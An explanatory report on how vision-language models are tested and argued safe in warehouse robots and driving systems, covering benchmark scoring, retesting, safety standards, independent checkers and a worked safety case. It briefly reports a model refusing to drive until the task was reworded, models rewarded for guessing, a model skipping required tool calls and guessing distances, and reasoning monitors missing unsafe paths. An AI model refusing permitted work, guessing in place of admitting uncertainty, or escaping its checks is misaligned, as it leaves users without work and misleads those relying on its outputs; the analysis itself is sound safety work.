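Claude Opus 5.5 never declined a question while exploring in ActSpace-Bench, and the scoring gave it no incentive to. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a general problem, because most evaluations give no credit for admitting uncertainty, while a guess might earn some. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore train them to guess. Kalai and colleagues want to change how established benchmarks are scored, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave the main incentive to guess in place.

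One possible change is a penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points. A model that is right with probability q expects to gain q − c(1 − q) by answering, which is positive only if

q > c / (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always raises a model's expected score. With a penalty of c = 9, guessing raises it only when the model has more than a 90% chance of being right, and with c = 99, more than 99%. For distances, the penalty could apply only to estimates that are too long by a dangerous amount.

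A badly designed score can also reward a system for giving no answer. In Patel and Jung's measure, a frame in which the system discards every detection counts as having no wrong detections. Some thresholds met the limit in a new condition mainly by discarding most of the correctly detected cars, which would then never reach the program that plans the vehicle's path. Patel and Jung therefore also report the share of correct detections that each threshold keeps. A robot's test likewise needs to report both the errors and the share of correct estimates kept, because a model that always answers "cannot determine" makes no distance errors but never lets the robot move.

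### After an update

Google shut down Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on 31 August, about three months after Wang and colleagues published their test results for it, so nobody can repeat the test. Google tells developers to upgrade by replacing the model's name in their code, but the new model's errors are unknown until someone measures them.

A robot needs to be tested again when its model is replaced, even if the new model has a better average score. Suppose the old model misjudged ten scenes in a test of 1,000, all in low sun, and the maker programmed the robot to slow down in low sun. If the new model misjudges only five, all involving people in dark clothing, its score is better, but the robot's programming doesn't protect against those errors.

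Results depend on the surrounding software as well as the prompt. Ramabadran and colleagues say their results compare models together with the applications that ran them. GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive until the researchers reworded the task and changed what the tools reported. The table shows which of the robot maker's evidence remains valid after each kind of change.

| Evidence | New model version | New prompt | New camera |
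|---|---|---|---|
| Brake tests and stopping distances | Valid, once the maker remeasures the delay | Valid, once the maker remeasures the delay | Valid, once the maker remeasures the delay |
| How often people kneel or step out | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Recorded images with measured distances | Usable for a new test | Usable for a new test | Mostly unusable |
| List of triggering conditions | A starting point | A starting point | A starting point |
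| Error rates and the bounds based on them | Invalid until retested | Invalid until retested | Invalid until retested |

The recordings are the most valuable item in the table. If the maker has stored 300,000 encounters with ten images each, a new model has to process three million images. At one second per image, that takes 35 days on one copy of the model or about eight hours on a hundred. Collecting the encounters again would take the fleet of fifty robots about three months.

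Replaying old images can't fully test a new model, because the model might have made the robot slow down earlier, and the robot would then have seen different images. The maker therefore still needs some trials with the machine moving. If the maker also uses the same recordings to choose among many versions, the version that scores best may just happen to suit those recordings, as with the 20 prompts. Keeping part of the collection for a final test reduces this problem, but only if engineers don't reuse that part after every failure.

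### What benchmarks can contribute

Researchers can fairly reply that they built benchmarks to guide research, not to certify safety. Pham and colleagues state that their test measures contact and doesn't certify physical safety. Wang and colleagues list the limits of their test, including that it doesn't check whether a warning would prevent a collision. The fault lies mainly with anyone who presents such a score as proof that a machine is safe near people.

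Benchmarks are much better at ruling out a model than at approving one. If a model makes five dangerous overestimates in 1,000 independent and representative trials, its true rate is above about 0.2% with 95% confidence. That is nearly 200 times the robot's limit, so the maker can reject the model after an afternoon of testing. Even an unrepresentative test can save time, since a model that can't judge distances in a tidy, well-lit room is unlikely to manage in a warehouse.

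Present evaluations also help a maker decide what to test next. TouchSafeBench shows that models overlook contact with furniture more often than contact with people, so a robot's maker should include shelving and pallets in its own trials. SAFERELBENCH gives a reason to check every step of a task, and EmbodiSafety offers a way to score caution and recklessness separately. A maker can ignore the published scores and run these methods with its own camera, prompt and model version, on people at distances it has measured.

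## How can a system that uses these estimates be argued safe?

A maker can build a safe robot without proving its VLM accurate, provided something else prevents the collision when the model reports 2.6 m for a person 1.8 m away. Most safety arguments for machines with a VLM rely on this. Engineers disagree about how much of the argument must still cover the model and what should count as proof.

### Four positions on what has to be proved

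Some engineers would keep the VLM out of safety functions and certify an independent layer. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that every command should pass through a layer the model can't bypass. The layer should share no parameters or training objectives with the model, and as little training data as possible. Their best argument is that safety training improves a model's typical behaviour but leaves nothing to stop the motors when the model is wrong. The layer's physical checks can also be simple enough to certify under existing standards. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, takes a similar approach. According to its *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), its VLM advises the planner about unusual scenes but outputs no trajectories, and a faster system with formal safety rules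 keeps control.

Others would add AI-specific standards to the existing ones, because a component outside the safety function can still cause harm. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that offers hands-off driving only on motorways. An AI component wrongly locates the car on the motorway when it is on a similar road nearby. The driver accepts and lets go of the wheel, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

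Abbaspour and colleagues rate this event as only quality management (QM) under ISO 26262, partly because the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because the event could injure someone and drivers can't always easily avoid it. Abbaspour and colleagues would therefore analyse QM-rated AI components under ISO 21448 too, and apply ISO/PAS 8800 wherever that analysis finds a hazard.

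Their sample requirements, offered as a proof of concept, also show how hard such requirements are to write. The component must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. If it classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The 99% rule would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, so only the limit of one false classification has any effect.

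A third group wants a safety case built around goals, leaving the maker to choose how to meet them. The main standard of this kind is UL 4600. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It gives non-exhaustive lists of topics to consider and calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". Underwriters Laboratories quotes Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who led the standard's development, as saying that this approach gives the flexibility that a quickly evolving technology needs. Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman* argues that traditional standards assume a person will decide when it is too dark or icy to operate, whereas an autonomous machine has to make that decision itself.

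ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), known as ISO/TS 5083, gives similar guidance for cars at automation Levels 3 and 4. Its layered safety case covers acceptable risk, design, validation and monitoring on the road, and an annex covers AI. ISO marked it for revision in December 2025. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines the two standards in its title on the grounds that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient at Level 3 and above. Neither UL 4600 nor ISO/TS 5083 was written for warehouses, but the first edition of UL 4600, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), notes that many of its prompts also suit other autonomous ground vehicles.

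The main weakness of a safety case is that the system's maker writes it. The maker can support a goal such as "the robot keeps clear of people" with weak evidence, and an assessor has to notice. *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) also questions the usual definition of a safety case, which concerns safety in a given operating environment, because real environments change and nobody can define them completely.

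The remaining option is to judge the whole system by its record. If a fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers do, it arguably matters little how its model estimates distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has the strongest evidence of this kind. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* reports well over 100 million fully autonomous miles, with more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. This is much stronger evidence of safety than any benchmark score. Even so, Waymo doesn't rely on its record alone. It releases a new version only after finding no unreasonable risk under its safety framework.

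The record is less informative about deaths, because 100 million miles is only about 160 million km, and *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* estimates that human drivers in Germany covered at least 250 million km per death in 2019. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, add that matching the human average isn't enough, because that average includes drunk and careless drivers. They would also require a company to eliminate unreasonable risks and to be open about which risks it considers unreasonable. Koopman, quoted by James (2026) in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*, objects to relying on testing at all, calling it a "big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety".

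The warehouse robot's maker can't use a record of past operation to show that the robot is safe. To show, for example, that a serious injury happens less than once in 10 million close encounters, it would need 30 million encounters without a serious injury. The fleet of fifty robots has 1.25 million close encounters a year, so this would take 24 years, and the robots would have to operate without this proof until then.

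A safety case can combine these positions by including an independent certified layer, an ISO/PAS 8800 analysis and a fleet's record as evidence. For the robot's stop function, the independent layer is the easiest to defend, because engineers already know how to rate a laser scanner. That layer helps less when the danger doesn't depend on distance.

### A checker with a veto

The independent layer usually takes the form of a checker, which works in four steps:

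1. The planner, which may use the VLM's estimate, proposes a motion.
2. The checker measures the gap with its own sensor and calculates whether the robot could still stop in time.
3. If it could, the checker lets the motion through.
4. If it couldn't, the checker applies the brakes, and the planner can't override it.

*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) traces this design to the Simplex architecture of 2001, which pairs a complex, capable controller with a simple, conservative one that takes over when necessary. NVIDIA's driving system uses a related arrangement, with a conventional safety stack running in parallel with an end-to-end AI driver.

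Suppose the warehouse robot has a laser scanner that can trigger the brakes within 0.1 s. At 1.0 m/s, the robot then needs 1.19 m of separation. If the VLM reports 2.6 m for a worker who is 1.8 m away, the planner keeps the robot moving, and the scanner triggers the brakes when the gap reaches 1.19 m. The robot stops abruptly, but the overestimate does not cause a collision.

A separate checker is also more reliable than an instruction in the prompt. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes Safety Chip, which enforced expert-checked rules on a four-legged robot. The robot stayed safe as the number of rules grew, but it didn't when the same planner received the rules in its prompt instead.

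The checker still has to check what matters for safety, which here is the distance to other vehicles. The monitor in *Causal Scene Narration* doesn't measure that distance. It compares a driving model's planned path with the navigation command, and if the command is to go straight on, a path that runs into the stopped van can be consistent with it. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that compare a driving model's written reasoning with its path. Some unsafe paths matched the reasoning, and false alarms were common. If a car's model writes "van 30 m ahead, keep going" and the car keeps going, its path matches the reasoning, but it may still hit the van if the van is actually 22 m away.

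### How independent is the checker?

For two independent sensing systems that are each only as good as a human driver, *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) puts the probability that both fail at once at 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 50,000 times better than one human. If each system fails with probability p and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the probability is instead

P(both fail) = p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

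| Correlation ρ | P(both fail), for p = 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Improvement over one system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 50,000 times |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 times |
| 0.6 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 times |

Even a correlation of 1% removes almost all of the benefit. The 0.6 figure comes from *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, which found correlations close to this between the errors of networks with different training data and designs. Training the networks to make different mistakes could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made each network worse. Using data from different simulated sensors worked better, though the errors were still far from independent. The networks were small and classified simple images, so the figure won't carry over exactly to a VLM and a depth network.

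Some checkers share much with the models they check. *Pre-VLA* (2026) builds a fast monitor on what a foundation model has already learned, which saves computation but may carry over the model's blind spots. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that even models from different companies may share training data. Asking the same VLM about the next image is an even weaker check. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) recommends assuming that successive overestimates of distance are positively correlated unless there are strong arguments against it.

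Physically different sensors can also fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay data before a vehicle combines its sensor data, and wear that worsens the effects of bad weather. If a camera and a lidar share a faulty clock for their time stamps, both may label an old view of the aisle as current.

Mobileye and Waymo disagree about whether to process camera data separately from radar and lidar data. Mobileye's *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* argues that combining the three makes driving more comfortable but is bad for safety. Mobileye builds one complete system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, while Waymo combines all three in a single network. Separate systems make it easier to test each one and to argue that they are independent, but Waymo's record is good evidence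 that a car can combine data from all its sensors and still be safe.

### What a checker can't judge

A checker can't protect people from dangers it has no way to represent. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot handing someone a knife, where a collision filter can't infer the danger. They therefore propose two gates. A decision gate, which may use an AI model, rejects unsuitable plans, and an action gate enforces physical limits on every movement. The decision gate can be slow, so the action gate has to apply cautious limits until the decision arrives. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that the delay while a monitor diagnoses a problem may cause the collision the monitor is meant to prevent.

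A stop can also create a hazard. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot in place, still holding the pan. They propose that the robot keep at least 1 m from the child, instead of the 0.3 m needed to avoid a collision, then slow down and put the pan somewhere farther away. It should stop or ask for help only if it can't keep that distance. This is sensible, but it makes the checker more complicated, because the checker must now recognise a hot pan and a child, which a laser scanner can't do. The maker also has to show that it recognises them reliably.

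### Naming the object and measuring it separately

In another design, the VLM identifies the object and a geometric tool calculates the distance. Such tools raised a small model's score on indoor distances in *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (September 2026). The table shows how much the gain depended on the detector that drew the boxes around the objects.

| Source of the distance | Mean relative accuracy | Mean absolute error |
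|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.46 | 0.94 m |
| Tools with WildDet3D, the best detector | 0.74 | 0.48 m |
| Tools with Cube R-CNN | 0.32 | 1.25 m |
| Tools with a flat detector and a depth network | 0.32 | 29.8 m |
| Tools with OVMono3D | 0.26 | 1.56 m |
| Tools with perfect boxes | 0.94 | 0.13 m |

The model used the tools well. With perfect boxes, a fixed script that called the same tools scored 0.97, and letting the model choose the calls lowered the score by only 0.03. Almost all the remaining error came from the detectors, and three of the four detection methods did worse than the model alone. The 29.8 m average comes from a few absurd readings, the worst off by more than 10 km. A program could easily reject an error that large, but a 1 m error would look plausible.

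The average error with the best detector, 0.48 m, is still far too large for the warehouse robot's requirement. All the real detectors inferred depth from a single picture, so the tools made the calculation exact without adding a true measurement of depth. A robot could measure depth with lidar or a stereo camera instead.

The results may also overstate how much the tools help. The researchers used the objects' true positions to choose the clearest picture of each, which a robot can't do. When the model worked without the tools, they gave it all 16 pictures, so part of the gain from the tools may come from having fewer pictures to consider.

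The model answered without using the tools in about 3 to 6% of runs on most kinds of question, and in 23% of runs on questions about direction. If the warehouse robot's model did the same in its 100 daily encounters, the controller would receive a guess instead of a measurement about three to six times a day. A guess can also follow a failed tool call. Cube R-CNN found no box for at least one object in 15% of the distance questions, and the model then answered from the pictures. This raised its score slightly, because a guess sometimes earns points, but a robot should treat a missing measurement as "cannot determine". An ordinary program should therefore call the tool every time and reject any distance that has no matching measurement.

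Better measurement doesn't help if the model or the detector picks the wrong object. In one picture, Cube R-CNN placed the box for a dishwasher on the sink beside it. For collision avoidance, it is safer to measure the distance to the nearest thing in the robot's path, whatever it is. The VLM's ability to name objects is more useful for tasks such as finding the right bin.

### Letting the model only add caution

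A maker can also arrange the system so that the VLM can slow the machine down but never speed it up:

permitted speed = min(limit from the scanner, limit from the VLM)

If the scanner allows 1.0 m/s and the VLM detects a worker's elbow behind a pallet, the VLM can lower the limit to 0.5 m/s. If it misses the elbow, the limit stays at 1.0 m/s, the same as without a VLM. Gemini Robotics ER 2's stopping behaviour could be useful in this role, alongside a rated scanner.

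Avride's delivery robots use a VLM in a similar way. In *Context is king*, Nefedov (2026) explains that each robot sends a camera picture to a data centre every few seconds, with faces and number plates blurred. The VLM checks each picture for situations listed in its prompt, such as a crime scene or wet cement that looks like ordinary pavement. If it finds one, it alerts a remote assistant, who checks the live video. The VLM doesn't drive, because network delays and lost connections would make that unsafe.

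This suits dangers that the robot's other software can't recognise, but it can't guarantee a timely response. A robot moving at 1.4 m/s covers 7 m in five seconds, so it could be in the cement before the assistant has processed the picture. Avride also switches freely between VLM suppliers, which is reasonable for a source of extra warnings but would invalidate the error rates that a safety function relies on.

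Waymo gives its VLM more influence. One part of its driving model combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A second part, a VLM trained using Gemini, interprets rare scenes from camera images. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the VLM can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Both parts feed a decoder that generates the car's path, and a separate onboard validation layer checks it. Because the VLM's output affects the path, a mistake could make the path worse, not just more cautious. The safety argument therefore has to cover the validation layer, including what it can detect and how much it depends on the same sensors.

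Extra caution can cause harm. Abbaspour and colleagues note that some kinds of unwanted braking have high ASILs. A carmaker could limit the VLM to gentle braking at 2 m/s², which would slow the car from 50 to 28 km/h in three seconds. This would give the driver behind time to react, and an independent system could still brake hard for the van.

The arrangement also stops being caution-only if the maker starts to depend on it. For example, the maker might raise the robot's top speed to 1.5 m/s because the VLM reliably slows it near people. The robot then needs 1.67 m to stop safely. The VLM has become part of the safety function, because a scanner set to react at 1.19 m would react too late to protect a person the VLM misses.

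### A safety case for a driving model

Few published safety cases deal with models that act on language. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents one for SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that drives in a simulator and can take instructions from a passenger. The paper uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that divides a top claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The diagram also records the conditions under which the claims are meant to hold.

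The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. This claim assumes, among other things, that SimLingo runs in the CARLA simulator, that its sensor is a camera, and that other road users behave randomly. Yu and colleagues then add two reusable argument patterns, one for showing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and the other for showing that it accepts safe ones. They divide each pattern by driving situation, such as overtaking, reversing or crossing an intersection. To support the second pattern, they extend the hazard analysis to include safe events, which such analyses normally leave out.

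The patterns fill a gap, because older driving systems didn't take instructions from passengers. But whether an instruction is dangerous often depends on distance. "Overtake now" is safe when the oncoming car is 400 m away and dangerous when it is 100 m away. The case includes a claim that SimLingo processes camera information properly, but the patterns don't specify how accurately it must judge distance. Yu and colleagues leave uncertainty and inconsistent perception to future work. A carmaker that reused the patterns would have to add claims about both, as well as evidence from real roads.

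### A safety case for the warehouse robot

The same method works for the invented robot. In this version, a rated laser scanner can stop the robot within 0.1 s. The VLM chooses which side to pass people on and may lower the speed.

The top claim is that the robot will not hit a worker fast enough to injure them. It applies to speeds up to 1.0 m/s, on level, lit aisles, among adults who walk at up to 1.6 m/s. Six smaller claims support it:

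| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The scanner detects every person before the gap falls to 1.19 m | The scanner's certificate, trials with realistic figures standing, kneeling, lying and leaning out of shelves, and a survey of blind corners |
| The robot stops within the distance allowed | Brake tests with the heaviest load, worn tyres and a dusty floor, using the longest measured delay |
| The stop function rarely breaks | A failure-rate calculation for the required performance level, and tests with deliberately introduced faults |
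| Nothing the VLM outputs can weaken the stop | A separate computer for the scanner, and trials in which testers send false messages such as "area clear" or "person 100 m away" |
| The VLM doesn't make the robot depend on the scanner too often | Daily counts of scanner stops, with a limit that triggers a review, and new trials after every model or prompt change |
| Stopping doesn't create a new danger | Stability tests with a full load, and rules that keep the robot from waiting in front of fire exits |

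None of these claims requires the VLM's distances to be accurate. If the VLM reported 2.6 m for a worker at 1.8 m, the error could lead to an unnecessary scanner stop, which would count towards the daily limit, but it couldn't delay that stop.

The first claim is the weakest. A typical safety scanner sweeps a flat plane near the floor, so it can detect a worker's ankles but miss someone leaning into the aisle from a shelf at chest height. It also can't detect a worker behind a pallet. If that worker steps out 0.8 m ahead of a robot travelling at 1.0 m/s, the robot can't stop in time even if the scanner works perfectly, but at 0.5 m/s it can. The maker could use a map to limit the robot to 0.5 m/s at every blind corner, and add a second sensor that covers chest height.

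The VLM can recognise an elbow or a pair of legs behind a pallet, so it may detect some workers the scanner misses. The maker can find out how often it does so only by testing the two systems together on such cases. Suppose the scanner misses 1 in 1,000 workers who lean out of shelves, and the VLM slows the robot for 90% of the workers in a trial. Both systems would miss only 1 in 10,000 if the VLM also detected 90% of the workers the scanner missed. But the 90% is an average over everyone in the trial. If the VLM detects only half of the workers the scanner missed, perhaps because they are also hard to see in the picture, both systems miss 1 in 2,000. If the maker claims credit for the VLM in the safety case, the VLM becomes part of the safety function and needs the same quality of evidence as the scanner.

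Without the scanner, the first claim would depend entirely on the VLM, which would then have to meet the robot's limits on error and reaction time.
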